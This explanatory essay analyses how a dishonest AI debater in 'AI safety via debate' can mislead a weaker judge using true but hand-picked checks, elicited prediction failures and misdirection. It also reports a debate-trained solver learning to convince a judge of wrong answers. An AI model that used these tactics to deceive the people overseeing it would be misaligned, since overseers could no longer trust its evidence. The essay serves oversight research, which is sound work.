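# Cherry-picked and misleading demonstrations by dishonest debaters

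## Debates in which the judge predicts a result and then sees it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a human or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, starts from the idea that people can train an AI by rewarding the answers they judge to be good, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a flaw is too subtle for a person to find, training rewards whatever looks right. A second AI of equal ability might find the flaw, and debate gives it a reason to point the flaw out.

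Some researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The discussion below covers only debate before a judge.

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a reward of this kind to train a model at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is training on rewards that come from an AI judge. The model solves a mathematics problem in one role and attacks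 the solution in another, and a weaker model votes eight times on who is right. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure and be wrong at each step, so the debate ends only when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears one line of argument and never hears most of the relevant considerations, such as beaches, the weather in February, or Hawaii. If both debaters play well, that line is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a stronger reply in another line would have used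 it.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training two copies of a model against each other should push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous, but they reply that the same training makes its opponent better at exposing deceit.

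The claim looks strongest when a dispute can be narrowed to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers lie below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob names the bad half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same process in general terms, with debaters zooming in on flaws until a human can judge directly.

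Outside arithmetic, the claim has to be tested empirically, as Irving and colleagues say, and the evidence from training is encouraging, with a caveat. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a solver with no critic learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and the judge's verdicts grew steadily less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. The honest side's advantage therefore depended on having an opponent and on rules that people had to tune.

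In the original game, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Researchers testing debate usually assign the sides instead. An honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, and a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer using whatever persuades the judge. The designers want to know whether honesty is the best strategy, which it is if the honest debater beats every dishonest one.

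### A judge who expects the wrong answer

Irving and colleagues already worried that a judge might believe the false answer before the debate starts. People tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion, and a short debate may not change their minds.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how much debate in words helps human judges. People chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, saw a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than two in five still chose the false statement after the debate. Accuracy did not improve in a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent.

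Debates about physics puzzles show how verbal arguments can mislead a judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 with human experts in place of AI debaters. One of their favourite questions was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, but a dishonest debater can argue that the ice sinks lower once the air escapes, displacing more water and making it spill over. This argument uses "displacement" in two senses, and explaining the trick takes more words than performing it. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

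An honest debater facing such a judge can float ice in a glass of water, ask the judge to write down where the water level will end up, and let the ice melt. The result does not depend on what anyone meant by "displacement". A judge who wrote "higher" then has to explain its own mistake, and can't attribute it to the other side's eloquence. This is an elicited prediction failure, in which the judge makes a prediction because a debater asked for one and then sees it fail.

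Science teachers have worked this way for more than forty years, under the name predict-observe-explain. Gunstone and White (1981), in *Understanding of gravity*, used it on first-year physics students at Monash University in Australia, in the opening week of the 1980 lecture year, before any university teaching could affect them. The students predicted what would happen in a physical situation, watched it happen, and had to explain any discrepancy. Gunstone and White credit the procedure to Champagne, Klopfer and Anderson at the University of Pittsburgh, whose first name for it, according to Kearney, in *Classroom Use of Multimedia-supported Predict–Observe–Explain Physics Tasks*, was "Demonstration, Observation and Explanation". The method suits questions on which people have confident and mistaken intuitions. In one of Kearney's own tasks a ball drops from the top of a mast while the boat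 moves forward at a constant speed, and students say whether it will land behind the mast, at its foot or in front of it. (At its foot.)

TU Delft's teaching guide *Predict Explain Observe Explain* illustrates the steps with two stones, one large and one small. The teacher first explains how the trial will run. Every student then writes down which stone will land first, and why, and the class hears the range of predictions. The teacher drops the stones, and each student writes down what happened before anyone discusses it, since students otherwise adjust their observations to fit the discussion. The teacher repeats the drop until everyone agrees on the result. The class works out an explanation only after everyone agrees. The teacher then looks for cases with a different result, such as a flat sheet of paper, which air resistance slows.

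In a debate, the judge takes the place of the class and one debater takes the place of the teacher. The classroom steps need little change, but the debater's motives may differ from the teacher's. Teachers choose demonstrations because the results are surprising (the guide recommends a book of more than 400 such demonstrations). This does no harm, because the teacher wants the class to learn the truth and mentions the exceptions without being asked. A debater also chooses what to show but is rewarded for winning, so a dishonest one can follow the classroom procedure exactly and still mislead the judge.

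A judge may also see a result that no one can explain. Barnes and colleagues had this problem with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos proved what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for it. The researchers wanted debates to depend on understanding, so they decided to avoid such questions. Without an explanation, a judge knows one result for certain but has little idea how far it generalizes.

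### A dispute over a thousand jobs

The discussion from here on uses a made-up example. A firm has an old and a new scheduling program, each of which decides the order in which its computers run jobs. The firm can replay any of 1,000 archived jobs under both programs and time the results. Two debaters disagree about which program is faster, meaning faster on more of the archived jobs, and both know the result for every job. The judge knows that one program is faster on 900 jobs and the other on 100, but not which is which, and has time to watch only a few replays.

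The new program is in fact faster, and the judge starts out 80% confident that it is. The honest debater argues for the new program, and the dishonest debater argues for the old one.

A check is a test, measurement, calculation or quotation whose result the judge can verify. Replaying one job under both programs is a check. Irving and colleagues likewise require that anything a debater reveals cannot be a lie, since nobody can usefully debate how a hidden coin landed. The pool of checks is every check a debater could have run, here 1,000 replays. A demonstration is a check that a debater chooses from the pool and presents to the judge to support an answer.

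Suppose the dishonest debater picks a job and asks the judge which program will finish it sooner. The judge predicts the new one, but the old one wins. The clock was accurate and nobody lied, but the judge's prediction about this job was wrong even though the judge was right about the question being debated.

How far should such a result move the judge? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if one answer is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is true. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* gives the underlying principle, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965. A result supports one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. Bayes' rule then says what to do with the ratio. In its odds form it is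 a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

or, for two rival answers A and B and a result e,

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(e | A) / P(e | B)]

where P(e | A) stands for the probability of seeing e if A is true.

Suppose a random draw, rather than either debater, picks the job, and the old program wins. The old program would win a random job 900 times in 1,000 if it were the faster one, and 100 times in 1,000 if the new program were faster. The likelihood ratio is therefore nine to one in favour of the old program. The judge began at 80% for the new program, which is odds of one to four for the old one. Multiplying gives odds of nine to four for the old program, so the judge's confidence in the new one should fall from 80% to about 31%. This large swing is the correct response to one randomly drawn job, even though in this case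 it leads the judge away from the truth.

The judge should update on the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two answers, not on how surprising the result was. In the murder mystery in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, Professor Plum would use a lead pipe 60% of the time and Miss Scarlet 6% of the time, so a lead pipe is ten-to-one evidence for Plum's guilt over Scarlet's. If the figures were 10% and 1%, the pipe would be much more surprising but equally strong evidence. A result that is equally probable under both answers has a ratio of one and should not change the judge's beliefs, however badly the judge failed to predict it.

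The nine-to-one ratio also applies only when the job is drawn at random, but in a debate the debaters choose it. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that the players in their image experiment could not lie about a pixel but could choose which pixels to reveal. A dishonest debater can misuse a demonstration in three ways. It can present an unrepresentative check, whose result is genuine but differs from what most of the pool would show, by picking from the 100 jobs one on which the old program wins. It can get the judge to mispredict something irrelevant to the dispute, such as which program takes up less disk space, and present the surprise as evidence about speed. Or it can use misdirection, as stage magicians do, steering what the judge notices, remembers, infers or chooses so that the judge misses how the result came about. For instance, it can invite the judge to pick any job from a shortlist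 on which the old program always wins.

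## How strongly a failed prediction persuades

A misleading demonstration works only if the failed prediction changes the judge's mind, and teachers and psychologists have measured how often that happens. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) studied a Harvard physics course of 133 premedical students that included seven demonstrations over a semester. In one, two balls race along tracks that start and end at the same points, but one track dips in the middle. Each week, some groups of students watched the demonstration and heard the instructor explain it, some recorded a prediction first, some recorded a prediction first and discussed the result with classmates afterwards, and some did not see the demonstration. The groups rotated, so every student experienced each arrangement about equally often.

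At the end of the semester, 122 students took a test that described the same seven situations without mentioning the demonstrations. They had to say what would happen and why.

| What students did | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
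| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Students who only watched the demonstration explained the physics correctly two percentage points more often than students who had seen no demonstration, a gap that chance could easily account for. Predicting the outcome first took two more minutes and raised correct explanations by eight points over seeing no demonstration. Crouch and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions and treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect of predicting first was 0.35 for outcomes and 0.18 for explanations.

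The judge in a debate will see the check either way, so the relevant comparison is between students who predicted the result and students who only watched. That gap is smaller, at seven points for outcomes and six for explanations. With around 200 answers per group, chance could produce gaps of that size, and Crouch and colleagues tabulate significance tests only against the students who saw nothing. Pooling the two groups that predicted gives a clearer difference on outcomes, 79% against 70% for the students who only watched.

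One of the seven demonstrations, a loaded beam resting on two scales, seemed to do harm. Mazur (2023) reports in *Classroom demonstrations* that 18% of the students who only watched it later gave the correct readings, compared with 30% of those who never saw it. The harm did not last. On a related exam question, students who had only watched did as well as those who had predicted the outcome, and both groups did better than those who had not seen the demonstration.

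Most predictions in the Harvard course failed, and the way the instructor asked for them seems to have affected the failure rate. Students were correct in 26% of predictions when they chose from a list of possible outcomes, and in 41% when they wrote a prediction in their own words before seeing the list. Crouch and colleagues suggest that open questions made students think harder, or that plausible wrong options misled them. In a debate, the debater who asks for the prediction may also write the options, and so has some control over how often the judge predicts wrongly.

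### What the judge sees

In introductory physics courses at two large universities, about one in five student observations of lecture demonstrations contradicted the actual outcome. Students who already understood the physics observed and remembered the result more accurately. Students who predicted the outcome first were roughly 20% more likely to observe it correctly, whether or not their prediction was right. Students learned the underlying concept only if they had observed the result correctly.

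A judge who writes down a prediction is less likely to misperceive the result of a check. In the dispute over melting ice, a judge who never committed to an answer might watch the water stay level and come away believing that it rose a little. Correct predictions help as much as wrong ones, so an honest debater can ask for a prediction before every check and doesn't need to look for checks that will surprise the judge.

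Predicting the result of a check does not protect a judge if the check was badly chosen. Suppose the dishonest debater in the scheduling dispute replays one of the few jobs on which the old program wins. A judge who wrote "new program" beforehand will register the result accurately but won't know why the debater picked that job. The judge will also remember this unrepresentative result more clearly because the prediction was wrong.

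### Surprise and learning

Predicting might help simply because it makes people think about the question. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge, in *When generating a prediction boosts learning* (2018), designed an experiment to separate that effect from surprise. Thirty-six students in Frankfurt ranked 12 European countries by population, saw 40 pairs of those countries with their true populations, and ranked them again. For one set of countries, before seeing the figures, they said which country in each pair had more people. For another set, they saw the figures first and then said what they would have expected. The two conditions required the same knowledge and differed only in order.

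Students learned more when they predicted first. Their average ranking error fell from 2.33 places to 0.90, compared with a fall from 2.12 to 1.11 when they gave their expectations afterwards. The difference was a medium effect, about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.497), even though students saw the figures for more than twice as long when they gave their expectations afterwards.

Brod and colleagues also filmed the students' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Unexpected figures widened the pupils only when the student had made a prediction. People who see a result first apparently find it easy to feel they would have expected it. Students with a stronger pupil response also tended to learn more, but the correlation of 0.34, in a sample of 33, is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. In a second task, on football scores, predicting improved memory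 only for results that contradicted the prediction.

Adults outside universities respond to failed predictions too. *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (2021) reports two studies, one with 704 online participants and one with 1,073 people matched to the US census. Participants rated a set of beliefs, saw evidence about them, and rated them again. Some also predicted the evidence before seeing it. Belief change increased linearly with the size of the prediction error. This held for both Democrats and Republicans, and for neutral beliefs as well as those that either party favours.

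A large prediction error often comes with a strong likelihood ratio, but a dishonest debater can look for checks that produce a large error and a weak ratio, or for results that are irrelevant to the question.

Surprise does not always lead to learning, however. *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* (Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2020) repeated the population task with 51 children aged 9 to 12. The children's pupils widened when their predictions failed, as the students' had. But the children learned no more from predicting than from giving their expectations afterwards, and those who showed more surprise did not learn more.

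The football task suggested a reason. Children remembered 38% of the scores that fitted their predictions and 21% of those that did not. The drop was smaller in children with better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (correlation 0.40). The researchers tested this ability by asking children to press the button on the opposite side from a flower on a screen. Children who knew more about the teams did worse on unexpected scores, presumably because they had more prior knowledge to hold back. A judge with firm background knowledge may have the same difficulty.

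A later project had more favourable results for children. According to its final report, *Is asking students to generate predictions an effective technique*, published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, predicting did help children revise misconceptions. The children were more surprised when the error was larger and when they had been more confident in the prediction. When the researchers accounted for the children's prior beliefs, the revisions came close to those of an ideal learner applying Bayes' rule.

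Good updating helps in a classroom, but it can mislead a judge in a debate, because it helps only when the judge has the right likelihood ratio. An ideal learner who mistook the dishonest debater's replay for a random draw would end up only about 31% confident in the new program. A stubborn judge who moved only from 80% to 60% would be closer to the truth.

### Judges who explain the result away

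A failed prediction often leaves people believing what they believed before. *Interactive lecture demonstrations* (Zimrot and Ashkenazi, 2007) describes a study of a first-year chemistry course at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In one demonstration, an instructor connected an airless glass bulb to a sealed flask of water below it and opened the valve between them. Two thirds of the students expected at least some of the water to rise, because they thought a vacuum pulls. The water stayed where it was, because no outside air could get into the flask to push it up.

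Zimrot and Ashkenazi interviewed 12 students three times during the course and distinguished three levels of change. Students at the high level remembered the result and explained it correctly. Students at the medium level remembered it and knew their old idea had failed, but replaced it with another wrong one. One such student had learned that a vacuum is not a force and still insisted that it pulls. Students at the low level did not remember the result, and a few believed they had seen what they expected. One gave her own wrong prediction as the outcome. When the interviewer told her the water had stayed down, she suggested that liquids might behave differently from gases.

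The researchers then compared two years of the course. In 2003, 141 students predicted and discussed the demonstrations throughout. In 2002, 115 students did so for the first half of the course and only watched the demonstrations in the second half. On a surprise test covering the second half, the 2003 students averaged 2.55 out of 5 and the 2002 students 2.02, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Low-level answers still made up 34% of the total with prediction and discussion, compared with 52% without. Zimrot and Ashkenazi acknowledge that the discussion, rather than the failed predictions, may have caused the difference.

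In 1998, after earlier work in 1993, the psychologists Chinn and Brewer published a list of eight ways undergraduates respond to anomalous data, meaning results that contradict what they believe. Zimrot and Ashkenazi draw on this list. The table applies it to a judge who correctly believes that the new scheduling program is faster and then sees the old one win a replay.

| Response | What the judge might think |
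|---|---|
| Ignoring | Nothing, because the result goes unnoticed |
| Rejection | "The clock must be wrong." |
| Uncertainty | "I'm not sure I can believe that timing." |
| Exclusion | "One job has nothing to do with the question." |
| Abeyance | "Someone will explain this later, and I'll turn out to be right." |
| Reinterpretation | "The new program was still loading, so it wasn't really slower." |
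| Peripheral change | "The new program is faster, except on jobs like this one." |
| Theory change | "The old program is faster after all." |

A teacher would count the first seven responses as failures, because the student keeps the misconception. In this dispute, those responses leave the judge with the right answer, and the dishonest debater has fooled only the judge who gives up the old belief. "Except on jobs like this one" even describes the archive accurately. Stubbornness still isn't a good policy, because the clock was accurate, and a judge who rejects every unwelcome timing will also reject an honest debater's. But people who design debates should be careful about training judges to stop explaining results away, because a judge needs to be able to discount a result for a good reason, such as how the debater came to pick it.

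### True figures chosen to mislead

Everything the teachers demonstrated was true and representative of the physics or chemistry in question. The studies therefore show how strongly a failed prediction can persuade, but not whether the method is safe when the person using it wants to mislead.

The closest test of that comes from research on climate change. Ranney and Clark (2016) had people estimate a quantity and then told them the true figure. In one experiment, 104 Berkeley undergraduates received figures that were true but cherry-picked to cast doubt on global warming. Ranney and Clark did not publish the items, but they illustrate the kind they had in mind with the statement that the Earth cooled by 0.2°F between 1940 and 1975. That is correct, but the cooling was a small dip in more than 130 years of warming.

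Students who saw two of the figures lowered their acceptance of global warming from 6.5 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale, and their rating of their own knowledge from 5.0 to 4.5. Students who saw eight rated their acceptance at 5.9 and their knowledge at 2.9, but they took no test beforehand, so the comparison is with the other group's starting scores. Ranney and Clark note that acceptance moved towards the middle of the scale, which looks more like confusion than a switch to the opposite view. Confusion might be enough for a dishonest debater, since a judge who has lost confidence in its own knowledge has little to rely on except the debaters.

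In a companion experiment with 38 online participants, seven representative figures raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8. The same procedure could therefore move people towards the truth or away from it, depending on which figures it used. Neither experiment included a group that saw the figures without estimating first, so they cannot show how much the failed estimates added to the effect. Ranney and Clark cite earlier work in which figures had less effect on people who had made no estimate, because they were more prone to hindsight and rationalization.

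Surprising figures alone did little to change students' views in *Knowledge Helps* (Clark, Ranney and Felipe, 2013). After 60 students saw eight accurate, surprising figures that supported the scientific consensus, their confidence in their own knowledge fell from 5.3 to 4.0, but their acceptance of climate change barely moved, from 6.71 to 6.67. In the same paper, a 400-word explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat raised acceptance from 6.20 to 6.54, though readers rated it much less surprising than the figures, at 2.9 against 4.8. Without an explanation for a result, people may learn mainly that they were wrong. This suggests that a debater, honest or dishonest, will persuade more effectively with a failed prediction by supplying a ready explanation for it.

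None of these students heard from an opponent. Velautham and Ranney, in *Global Warming, Nationalism, and Reasoning With Numbers*, came closer to a debate by showing people a mixture of representative and misleading figures about global warming. Participants' acceptance of global warming rose. They did not conclude that all the figures were equally dubious, which is mildly encouraging for debates in which both sides present checks. But the experimenters chose the mixture, and nobody was presenting figures to win a debate.

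### From students to judges

The results probably carry over broadly to adult human judges, since university students are adults and the large online studies reached well beyond campus. Political loyalty seems to be a minor obstacle. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, reports two preregistered American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested whether people on the right, or at both extremes, change their beliefs less in response to evidence. Conservatives were somewhat more rigid, but the association was weak, with a coefficient of about 0.05.

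The size of the effect in a debate is much harder to predict. Most of these experiments measured memory, understanding or small changes in ratings, while a debate ends in a verdict. A judge also knows that at least one debater may be trying to mislead, whereas students rarely suspect this of a physics lecturer. That suspicion could weaken the effect of a failed prediction, but it might not, because the judge made the prediction and watched the check itself, so it doesn't have to take anyone else's word for the result. The results from children are the least useful guide to adults, except as a warning that a person can be visibly surprised and learn nothing.

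The human evidence suggests what to test in AI judges, but it is a weak guide to the results. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected the judgments of people but not those of weaker AI models, and Kenton and colleagues' AI judge had its own bias toward long attacks. The reasons predicting helps people may not apply to AI judges either. A language model lacks the pupil response seen in people, and it usually receives a result as text that it can reread, so it has less need of a prediction to observe the result correctly. However, its failed prediction stays in the transcript, where the debater can keep pointing to it.

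The Frankfurt design would show whether predicting a result before seeing it changes an AI judge's verdict. An experimenter can give the judge the same result twice, once after asking for a prediction and once before asking what it would have expected, and compare the verdicts. Human participants need different materials for each condition because they remember the first. A model can start each run with no memory of the other, so any difference in its verdicts beyond the ordinary variation between runs would come from the order alone.

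## Checking whether a genuine result was hand-picked

When a prediction fails a check, the judge needs to find out how the debater came to run that check. In the scheduling dispute, how much a win for the old program should change the judge's mind depends on who picked the job and what they knew at the time.

If the job was picked at random, the earlier calculation still applies, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and the judge's confidence in the new program falls from 80% to about 31%.

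Now suppose the dishonest debater picked the job, knowing the results of all 1,000 and wanting one that the old program won. There are 900 such jobs if the old program is faster and 100 if the new one is, so the debater was certain to find one to show the judge either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the odds stay at one to four, and the judge should remain 80% confident that the new program is faster.

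As long as the jobs all look alike to the judge, 900 winning jobs count for no more than 100. Suppose the debater shows job 417. If the old program is faster, it wins job 417 with probability 900/1,000, and the debater picks that job from its 900 wins with probability 1/900. The product is 1/1,000. If the new program is faster, the figures are 100/1,000 and 1/100, and the product is again 1/1,000.

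Often the judge doesn't know how the job was chosen. Suppose the judge thinks that picking and a random draw are equally likely. Each probability is then an average of the two cases:

P(old wins the replay | old is faster) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

P(old wins the replay | new is faster) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.73. The odds for the old program rise from 0.25 to 0.43, and confidence in the new program falls to 1 / 1.43, about 70%.

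That is much closer to 80% than to 31%, because the result is itself a sign of picking. A debater who picks will always show an old-program win, but given what the judge believed beforehand, a random draw would produce one only 26% of the time. After the replay, the judge's estimate of the chance that the debater picked the job should rise from 50% to 79%. Even a judge who initially thought picking only 10% likely should use a ratio of 4.8 instead of 9.

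The same reasoning applies to statements. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on reasoning from selected facts, describes a coin that is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability rises to 89%. If the speaker would have reported any three heads, the probability is about 59%, because ten flips of either coin usually include at least three heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is only 6%.

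### Claims that one case can settle

Hand-picking does no harm when the claim is that something always or never happens. If someone says that the new program never loses, a single loss refutes the claim, however long the debater searched for it, because there would be no losses to find if the claim were true. Searching even helps, because if the program loses one job in 1,000, ten random replays have about a 1% chance of finding a loss, while a motivated opponent who knows the archive will find one every time. Hand-picking is also harmless when the claim is that something exists, since one example proves it.

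This is why picking causes no trouble in the debate over prime numbers. Bob attacks the half of the range that is worst for Alice, but an error in one half is enough to discredit her total.

The scheduling dispute is about which program is faster on most jobs. The judge knows that the slower program wins exactly 100 jobs, so the new program could be the faster one and still lose 100. The debater could therefore pick out and show 100 different losses by the new program without giving a careful judge any evidence against it. A 101st would prove that the old program is faster, but a judge with time for only a few replays will never see that many.

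A dishonest debater can treat a claim about most cases as a claim about all of them. This is easy when an honest debater gets carried away and says that the new program is "always" faster. The dishonest debater can then replay a run that the new program lost, which refutes that sentence but doesn't show which program wins more often. Ranney and Clark's example of a cherry-picked climate figure, the mid-century cooling, has the same weakness. It disproves steady warming, which nobody needs to claim, but doesn't disprove the long-term trend.

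One case can stand for many if they all behave alike. Floating ice behaves the same way in any glass of water, so it hardly matters who chose the glass. Programs, patients and households vary much more. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) cites the economist Allcott's study of trials of the Opower energy conservation program. The company chose the first ten sites, and the average effect there significantly overstated the effect at the next 101. The trials were randomized and had plenty of participants, but this could not correct for the choice of sites.

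### When picking makes a result more informative

So far the picked replay has been worthless because the debater was certain to find a win. If that isn't certain, the judge can learn something about the pool from the replay the debater picks. A debater with 900 wins to choose from doesn't need a strange one, so if it shows a one-second test job from a public holiday, the judge has some reason to think that ordinary wins were scarce. The replay may even count against the old program.

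*Strategic Sample Selection*, a 2021 *Econometrica* article by the economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, works out when a judge learns more from a selected result than from a random one. The University of Copenhagen summarizes it in *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*. One example is an oral exam in which the examiner can either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a larger batch. A good answer is less impressive when the candidate chose the question, but a bad one is damning.

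Suppose the judge knows how many results a debater saw and that the debater is showing the best one. How well the judge can then estimate the mean depends on how the results are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and it varies less than a single random result does, with a standard deviation of 0.59 rather than 1. A judge who subtracts 1.54 therefore gets a better estimate of the mean than one random result would give. If the results follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the best of ten varies more than a random result does, with a standard deviation of 1.24. The judge can still correct for the selection, but the estimate is worse than a random result would give.

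The general condition for whether selection helps or harms the decision maker uses the reverse hazard rate, which is the density of results at a given value divided by the probability of a result no higher than that value. The condition depends on the ratio of this rate when the true quantity is high to the rate when it is low. Selection always helps the decision maker if this ratio increases as the result rises (the rate is then "log-supermodular"), and always harms them if the ratio decreases.

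All this assumes that the judge knows k. A judge who mistakes the best of ten results for a random one will overestimate the mean by 1.54 standard deviations, no matter how precise the result is.

The effect of hand-picking also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. Suppose, in the scheduling dispute, that the debater for the old program has seen only two random jobs and must replay one of them. The debater can show the old program winning 99% of the time if it is faster, and 19% of the time if the new one is. A judge who starts out 80% confident in the new program and sides with whichever program wins the replay will be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for a random replay. If the judge instead starts out 80% confident in the old program, hand-picking raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. That judge's main risk is rejecting the old program because of an unlucky draw, and a debater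 who can choose between two jobs will rarely have to show a loss when the old program is faster.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses a sender who holds many true cases and can pass on only one. Both the sender and the receiver care about the truth, but the sender wants the receiver to act differently from how the receiver would choose to. A sender with many cases almost certainly holds one that would reveal the truth nearly exactly, but sends one from near the extreme instead. A receiver who knows the sender's preference can correct for the bias, so the sender gains nothing on average, but the corrected estimate is imprecise because extreme cases are thinly spread. This happens even when their preferences differ only slightly.

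These results are compatible with the benefits of selection that Di Tillio and colleagues found, because an extreme case can be more informative than a random one and still much less informative than the most representative case the sender had. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that when extreme cases are common enough, a receiver may do better to consult an ally who knows a single case than an expert with other aims. This is a difficulty for debate, which is meant to draw on the knowledge of experts whose aims the judge can't trust. A sender who can commit to a rule in advance generally sends the most representative case, which is one reason to settle how debaters choose checks before a debate begins.

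### How well people allow for picking

The theory assumes that the judge reasons perfectly about the debater's choice. Degan and colleagues tested people on a simpler model from *Persuasion bias in science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2017), which used it to study researchers who manipulate trials. In a Montreal laboratory, a computer filled two bins with 50 balls each, and each bin was equally likely to be all red or all blue. A player acting as the researcher chose one bin to open. An evaluator saw the colour and then either accepted both bins, earning a point for every red ball, or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned points only if the evaluator accepted.

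The researcher chose blind for 30 rounds and looked inside one bin before choosing for another 30. The obvious strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other if it is blue, and researchers used this strategy 84% of the time.

An evaluator should take into account whether the researcher peeked before choosing a bin. If the researcher chose blind and the bin is red, the average total is 75 points, because that bin holds 50 and the other is equally likely to hold 50 or none. If the bin is blue, the average is 25. If the researcher peeked, the evaluator sees red in three of the four possible combinations of colours, worth 100, 50 and 50 points, so the average drops to about 67. The evaluator sees blue only when both bins are blue and the total is zero. An evaluator who can keep 70 points should therefore accept red after a blind choice but reject it after a peek. One who can keep 10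 should accept even blue after a blind choice but reject it after a peek.

In theory, acceptance should fall from 100% to zero in every row below. In some sessions, a robot that always used the obvious strategy played the role of the researcher.

| Points the evaluator could keep | Colour shown | Researcher | Accepted after blind choice | Accepted after peek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Red | Human | 51% | 46% |
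| 70 | Red | Robot | 65% | 46% |
| 10 | Blue | Human | 60% | 43% |
| 10 | Blue | Robot | 88% | 37% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Neither drop was statistically significant with human researchers, but both were with robots. Degan and colleagues suggest that this was partly because evaluators were uncertain about a human researcher's strategy. The groups were small, at 18 evaluators each, and evaluators accepted a good bet only half the time in the blind rounds, so they were clearly not following the theory closely to begin with.

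Theory also predicts that being able to pick results should sometimes hurt the researcher, because evaluators become too suspicious to accept anything, but this never happened. Against evaluators who could keep 70 points, picking raised the researcher's chance of acceptance from 29% to 34%. Evaluators who could keep 10 or 40 points did slightly better under picking, while those who could keep 70, and so had the most reason to be sceptical, did slightly worse. The judge in the scheduling dispute resembles the 70-point evaluators, because the judge starts out 80% confident that the dishonest debater's answer is wrong.

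*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Enke on selection neglect, the failure to allow for how evidence was filtered. Most participants either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully, a large difference that an average can hide. If judges in a debate divide the same way, a panel might split over a hand-picked replay even though its members all saw the same timing and agree about the rest of the case.

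The paper also argues that people neglect selection less when the setting keeps reminding them of it. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* provides some support for this, reporting that people drew different conclusions from the same examples depending on how they thought the examples had been selected. Telling a judge before the replay that a debater chose this job takes little effort and probably helps.

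### True facts that mislead in practice

Selection is easy to see in a laboratory game with two bins, but harder to spot in a conversation, where the listener doesn't know how many other facts the speaker knows. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

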